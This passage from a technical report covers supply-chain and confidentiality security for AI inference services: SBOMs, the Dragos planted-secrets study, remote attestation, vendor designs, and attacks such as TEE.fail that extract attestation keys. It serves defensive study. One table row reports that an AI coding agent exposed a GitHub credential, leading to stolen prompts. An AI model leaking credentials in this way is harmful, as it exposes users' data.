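The last rule applies deny by default to components, and it is the only one that works against an attack nobody has noticed. It also takes the most work, since a serving image can contain hundreds of packages and each update needs approval. A lock file with digests gives much of the same protection for Python packages and acts earlier, before malware reaches the build machine. The SBOM rule is still useful as a second check because it covers images that a team built without the lock file or got from somebody else.

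All three rules depend on an accurate SBOM. An attacker who controls a supplier's release pipeline, as LiteLLM's attacker did, could publish a false SBOM with the malicious image. A signature from that pipeline would confirm only that the false SBOM came from the supplier. The company should make its own SBOM from each image it receives and sign it together with the image's digest.

An SBOM would save attackers some work in finding weak points, which worries some suppliers. Keeping it secret gives limited protection, because an attacker can often identify a public server's software by probing it. CISA accepts that suppliers may limit access to an SBOM as long as authorized customers can use the data in their security tools.

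### Evidence of time saved

The better argument for SBOMs is that they shorten the search after an attack. CISA says they significantly improve response time but gives no figure. Simberkoff's column makes the same claim for AI SBOMs, also without measurements. The G7 guidance is more careful. It says an SBOM isn't enough by itself and has to be connected to tools such as vulnerability scanners. There seems to be no controlled comparison of how long similar companies take to find a component with and without an SBOM.

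The LiteLLM attacks give some indirect evidence. On March 25, a day after the malicious releases, Dholakia and Jaffer pointed users to scripts that searched the records of automated builds on GitHub and GitLab for the two bad versions. Checksums for the versions that LiteLLM had audited followed on March 27. Companies that didn't know where they used LiteLLM had to search logs, machine by machine if necessary. A company with an up-to-date inventory could have begun its search as soon as it had the two version numbers.

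The timing was tighter in October, when the attacker was testing stolen cloud credentials within about four and a half hours. If that period began with the release at 11:39 UTC, a company that read Socket's warning at 13:41 had roughly two and a half hours to find the affected machines and revoke their credentials. A query over stored SBOMs should take minutes, leaving most of that time for the revocations. A search that began by asking each team what it had installed could easily have taken longer than two and a half hours.

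If the inventory misses the support agent, the example company could finish its search in five minutes and leave the malware running, which is worse than a slow search that finds it. The company can measure the speed and accuracy of its searches with a drill. An engineer adds a harmless package to one image as a dependency of a dependency, and a colleague who doesn't know where it is tries to find it using the SBOMs. They then repeat the drill with another image and without the SBOMs.

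## Proving to the caller which software is running

The operator of a serving stack makes all the checks described so far, and a caller can't see any of them. The example company is such a caller when its gateway forwards a support employee's question to an outside provider. Remote attestation lets the caller check which software the provider's machine has loaded, using a report signed by the machine's hardware.

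### Two million planted secrets

In November 2026 the industrial security company Dragos published a test of what happens to prompts after they leave the caller. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports three breached providers, stolen prompts and ignored privacy settings. Between July and November, the team sent widely used AI services nearly two million prompts containing unique web links and working credentials, including keys to empty Amazon cloud accounts (Constantin, 2026, *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*). Each secret went to one provider in a single request, so any later use showed which route had leaked (UA.News, *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains*).

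Attackers were taking data from three hosting providers, none of which knew until Dragos told them. In the largest breach, they copied every request that Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October, including a couple of hundred Amazon keys. They tested some of the keys within hours and used them in tens of thousands of calls to Amazon's services. The same hosts were processing real customers' prompts, which the attackers almost certainly copied too.

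Other leaks happened without a break-in. Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* reports that several resellers could read and keep customers' prompts using ordinary logging. Systems at a Chinese AI laboratory also opened the links in more than half of the prompts sent to its models from July through October. They did so for about two-thirds of the prompts marked for no data collection or Zero Data Retention, a setting under which a provider promises not to store prompts. Some visits came months after the only request that contained the link, which is hard to explain unless a copy survived. One visit alone doesn't prove that anyone kept the text, because software might open a link while answering a prompt.

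OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests to a pool of model hosts, responded within days. Its *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) reports no breach of OpenRouter's own systems. The company dropped three hosts and withdrew the Zero Data Retention label from 125 endpoints, some as a precaution. It is also adapting Dragos's method for continuous use.

### How remote attestation works

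Remote attestation usually relies on a trusted execution environment, a part of a machine whose memory the processor encrypts and isolates from everything else, including the operator's own administrators. Running programs this way is known as confidential computing. A typical exchange goes like this:

1. The software's publisher releases a list of the digests that a machine running each version should report.
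2. When the machine starts, each stage of the software computes the digest of the next stage before running it, and the processor adds the digest to a protected register.
3. The inference software creates a pair of keys and keeps the private key in protected memory.
4. The caller sends a fresh random number. The processor signs a report containing the register's value, the random number and a digest of the public key. The accelerator signs a similar report on its own firmware and settings.
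5. The caller checks that both signatures lead back to the chip makers' certificates, that the random number is the one it sent, and that the software matches a published release.
6. Only then does the caller encrypt the prompt with the machine's public key and send it.

The register in the second step works by chaining digests. If R is its current value and d is the digest of the next component, the processor computes:

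new R = SHA-256(R followed by d)

A program can add to this chain but can't set the register to a value of its choice. If an attacker replaces an early component, the replacement's digest enters the chain before the replacement runs, and nothing it does later can restore the expected value.

The random number prevents an attacker from reusing an old report. The public key protects against a dishonest host that forwards a genuine report from somebody else's machine, because that host couldn't decrypt the prompt.

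The report covers only what the machine measures. In the example stack, the storage initializer downloads the weights after the machine starts, so the report would identify them only if the software also added their digest to the register.

### Encryption, signed releases and promises

Ordinary encryption in transit protects a prompt only as far as the server that holds the certificate, which is often a proxy at the edge of the host's network. The proxy decrypts the prompt and passes it on. Moore noticed that a host had rejected some of the stolen requests before any model ran, which suggests that the attackers were copying traffic at this entry point. With attestation, the proxy would receive only encrypted text if the caller encrypted the prompt for the inference machine.

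A host can download a signed release and run something else. Attestation connects the release to a particular machine.

A contractual promise limits what the host may do, but it gives the caller no way to check whether the host complies. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), for example, promises eligible customers that the company won't keep prompts or answers after processing a request. Such a promise matters legally and commercially, but it doesn't bind an intruder. Constantin quotes Moore as writing that "a privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside."

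Three hosts have published explanations of how they lost control of prompts, and ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts y claves* summarizes these explanations in Spanish. The last column is an inference about what attestation could have done.

| Host | Its explanation | Likely effect of attestation |
|---|---|---|
| Together AI | An AI coding agent exposed a GitHub credential, and an outsider downloaded stored prompts from June and July | Callers could have refused software that stores prompts, if the host had published it |
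| Phala | An attacker took over a server that handled prompts on October 21 and 22, and possibly until November 8 | Uncertain, because it depends on how the attacker got in |
| Novita | A routing mistake sent some prompts to the model developer MiniMax between May 28 and November 11 | MiniMax couldn't have read prompts encrypted for a Novita machine |

ENTER.CO identifies these as the three hosts OpenRouter dropped. OpenRouter's statement links to their explanations but doesn't name the hosts, and Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* notes that Dragos hasn't named them either.

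Phala, which specializes in attested hosting, offers an attested version of its service for the model involved in its breach (*DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731*), but it is unclear whether the breached server was running that version.

Phala's product also shows how easily a caller can lose this benefit. Its *Private Inference* tells developers to change one address in their existing code and to save a receipt number from the answer when they need proof. An ordinary program used this way sends its prompt before checking anything. The receipt may help a later investigation, but only a client that verifies the machine first can keep a prompt from reaching the wrong machine. Phala's page for the DeepSeek model does recommend such a client.

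### Accelerators and encrypted weights

Confidential computing began on CPUs. NVIDIA extended it to accelerators with the H100, which encrypts data passing between itself and the CPU and signs reports about its own state. Both the CPU and the accelerator have to attest, because software on the CPU could copy the prompts it sends to the accelerator, even if the accelerator is trustworthy.

The slowdown is modest for large models. Zhu, Yin and colleagues measured an average of less than 7% for typical language model requests on H100 and H200 accelerators, and almost none for a model with 70 billion parameters. Some of these researchers worked for Phala, which sells the technology. In an independent 2025 study, Chrapek, Copik and colleagues found that throughput on an H100 fell by 4% to 8%, with smaller losses for larger batches and longer inputs. If the example company's servers generate 2,500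 tokens a second, a loss of that size would reduce their output to between 2,300 and 2,400.

Encryption slows model loading more, because all the weights have to cross the encrypted connection. NVIDIA put the speed of that connection on the H100 at roughly 4 GB a second. At that rate, loading the example model's 140 GB would take 35 seconds, compared with 4.4 seconds without encryption. The H100 also doesn't encrypt the fast links between accelerators, which a model uses when it spans several of them. NVIDIA's newer Blackwell accelerators do encrypt those links, and the company says the accelerators run at nearly full speed with protection on.

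Attestation can protect weights as well as prompts. Kliukovkin describes an existing KServe feature for models in object storage or on a hub. The storage initializer recognizes weights encrypted in the standard JWE format and decrypts them inside a trusted execution environment, so the bucket never holds readable weights. In such systems, a separate key service usually checks the machine's attestation report in place of the caller and releases the decryption key only if the report is acceptable.

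If the owner encrypts the weights with a public key, the company still needs a signature or a pinned digest, because an attacker who has that key can encrypt a substitute. Encryption, like a bandwidth cap, is worth the trouble only for weights that aren't public, such as an adapter trained on customers' conversations.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests too demanding for its phones and computers, is the fullest public example of attested AI serving. Apple described it in June 2024 and launched it that October. The servers use Apple's own chips and a cut-down version of its operating system.

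Apple adds each release's measurements to a public transparency log before putting the release into service. A user's device obtains attestations from a group of servers and compares each one with the log. The device then encrypts the request so that only servers running a listed release can decrypt it. If Apple started a server with an unlisted image, perhaps under pressure from a government, users' devices would not send it anything.

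The design is also meant to prevent Apple from singling out one person's requests. Requests pass through a relay run by another company, which hides the user's network address from Apple. They carry single-use credentials that show the user is entitled to the service without identifying the user. An attacker who controls a few servers therefore can't easily direct a chosen person's requests to them.

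Apple left out the remote shell and general logging system that administrators normally use to look inside a running machine. The servers can send out only the kinds of records that Apple defined and reviewed in advance, and they aren't supposed to keep a request after answering it. Each restart replaces the key that encrypts the server's data volume, so anything left on the volume becomes unreadable.

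Apple lets outsiders examine the software by publishing the image of every production release, source code for some security components, and a program that runs the server software on a Mac. It offers up to $1 million for reports of the most serious flaws. But most of the software is available only in compiled form, which is slow to analyze, and Apple allows itself up to 90 days after a log entry to publish the image. A harmful release could therefore serve users before outsiders could inspect it, although the log entry would remain as evidence.

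Users also depend on Apple to make the chips, write the server software, run the log and supply the device that performs the comparison. Attestation makes it harder for Apple to change the servers secretly, but it doesn't protect users if Apple also changes the software on their phones.

### Google, Meta and Anthropic

| Design | Status | Outside review |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Private AI Compute | In use on Pixel phones since November 2025 | NCC Group |
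| Meta's Private Processing | In use for WhatsApp message summaries since June 2025 | NCC Group and Trail of Bits |
| Anthropic's confidential inference | Published as a research design in June 2025 | None of a running service |

Google runs its Gemini models on its own accelerators, so it isn't limited to NVIDIA's version of confidential computing. The security company NCC Group found a timing leak in the relay that hides users' addresses. It also concluded that Google had strongly limited the exposure of users' data, unless Google as an organization decided otherwise. That exception matters because an operator that controls both the hardware and the approved software can change what it approves.

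Meta uses AMD processors and NVIDIA accelerators. An outside company keeps the log of approved releases, so Meta can't secretly change it on its own.

Anthropic wrote its design with Pattern Labs, a security firm now called Irregular. The design keeps prompts encrypted until they reach a small trusted program, which decrypts them and passes them to the accelerator. It is also meant to protect the model's weights, so it serves the developer's interests too.

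### Attacks on the hardware

A caller can trust a report only if the chip keeps its signing key secret. In October 2025 researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix showed how to steal such keys from recent server processors. Their attack, TEE.fail, uses a device costing less than $1,000 that fits between a memory module and its slot and records the traffic.

The traffic is encrypted, but the processors' encryption is deterministic: the same value at the same address always produces the same encrypted text. By watching for repeated patterns while a program computes a signature, the researchers could work out k, a secret number that the program uses once per signature. The signature consists of two public numbers, r and s. If z is the digest of the signed message and n is a public constant, the private key d follows directly:

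d = (s × k − z) / r, modulo n

A dishonest host with a stolen attestation key can sign a report for software it isn't running. The host can take the key from another machine it owns, so it doesn't have to attack the machine that serves customers. The caller's checks all pass, and the prompt goes to a machine with no protection. Researchers also used forged processor reports to defeat NVIDIA's protection for accelerators.

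Battering RAM, published a few weeks earlier by researchers at KU Leuven and two British universities, needs only about $50 of parts but works on an older type of memory. Its device behaves normally while the machine starts, then redirects the processor to different memory addresses. The researchers could read and alter protected data on Intel's processors, and on AMD's they could load a modified virtual machine whose report showed no sign of the change.

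Intel and AMD replied that these protections are not designed to stop physical attacks, and NVIDIA said that physical controls reduce the risk. Those answers are reasonable if the caller mainly fears remote intruders, and none of the three hosts' explanations after the Dragos study involves tampering with hardware. The answers are much less satisfactory if the caller fears the host, because the host controls who can open the machine.

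Phala accepted the criticism, writing that attestation doesn't show where software runs "or who can touch it". Its answer is to register the hardware identity of each server in a verified data center and let callers reject all others. This should stop a host from using a key taken from an unregistered machine, but it wouldn't stop a data center employee from tampering with a registered one. Apple photographs its servers' components in detail before sealing them, fits a tamper switch and checks them again on arrival, with an outside observer present for part of the process.

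Some attacks don't require physical access. StackWarp, which researchers at the CISPA Helmholtz Center published in January 2026, let a malicious host change what a program did inside a protected virtual machine on AMD processors. AMD issued fixes. Attestation reports include the processor's firmware version, so callers can refuse machines that lack such a fix, but only if their software checks the version.

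Even with every fix installed, callers have to trust the chip maker, because it designs the protections and certifies the keys. Outsiders can't inspect a processor as they can a software image. A chip maker that certified a false key, willingly or under legal pressure, could defeat the check without touching the host's machines.

### Faulty software with a valid report

Attestation identifies the software a machine is running but doesn't show that the software is secure. If a machine runs a version of SGLang that is on the caller's list of accepted releases but has a flaw like the one attackers used against NEAR AI, its attestation report will still be correct. An intruder who exploits the flaw after startup can then read prompts from inside the protected environment. Callers therefore need to remove vulnerable releases from their lists, much as the example company has to update a pinned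 digest.

Settings can undermine attested software too. When Trail of Bits audited Meta's system before launch, it found that the software read some environment variables that weren't measured. A malicious host could have used them to make the approved program load extra code without changing the report, so a caller who only compared the report with a published release would not have noticed. Meta fixed the problem.

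In June 2026, an attacker used a fault in Phala's management interface, which is outside the protected virtual machines, to replace the startup scripts on other customers' machines. Saving the change restarted each machine, and the new script copied the machine's secrets to the attacker's server. The attack affected only customers who got their keys from Phala's ordinary key service, not those who used its blockchain-based alternative. Phala says the attestation system itself wasn't compromised.

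The difference is probably who had to approve the new script. A changed script should produce a different measurement, but that protects the secrets only if the key service checks the measurement against a list the attacker can't edit. The example company should keep its list of approved measurements outside the host's management system, and test this setup by changing a startup script and confirming that the key service withholds the key.
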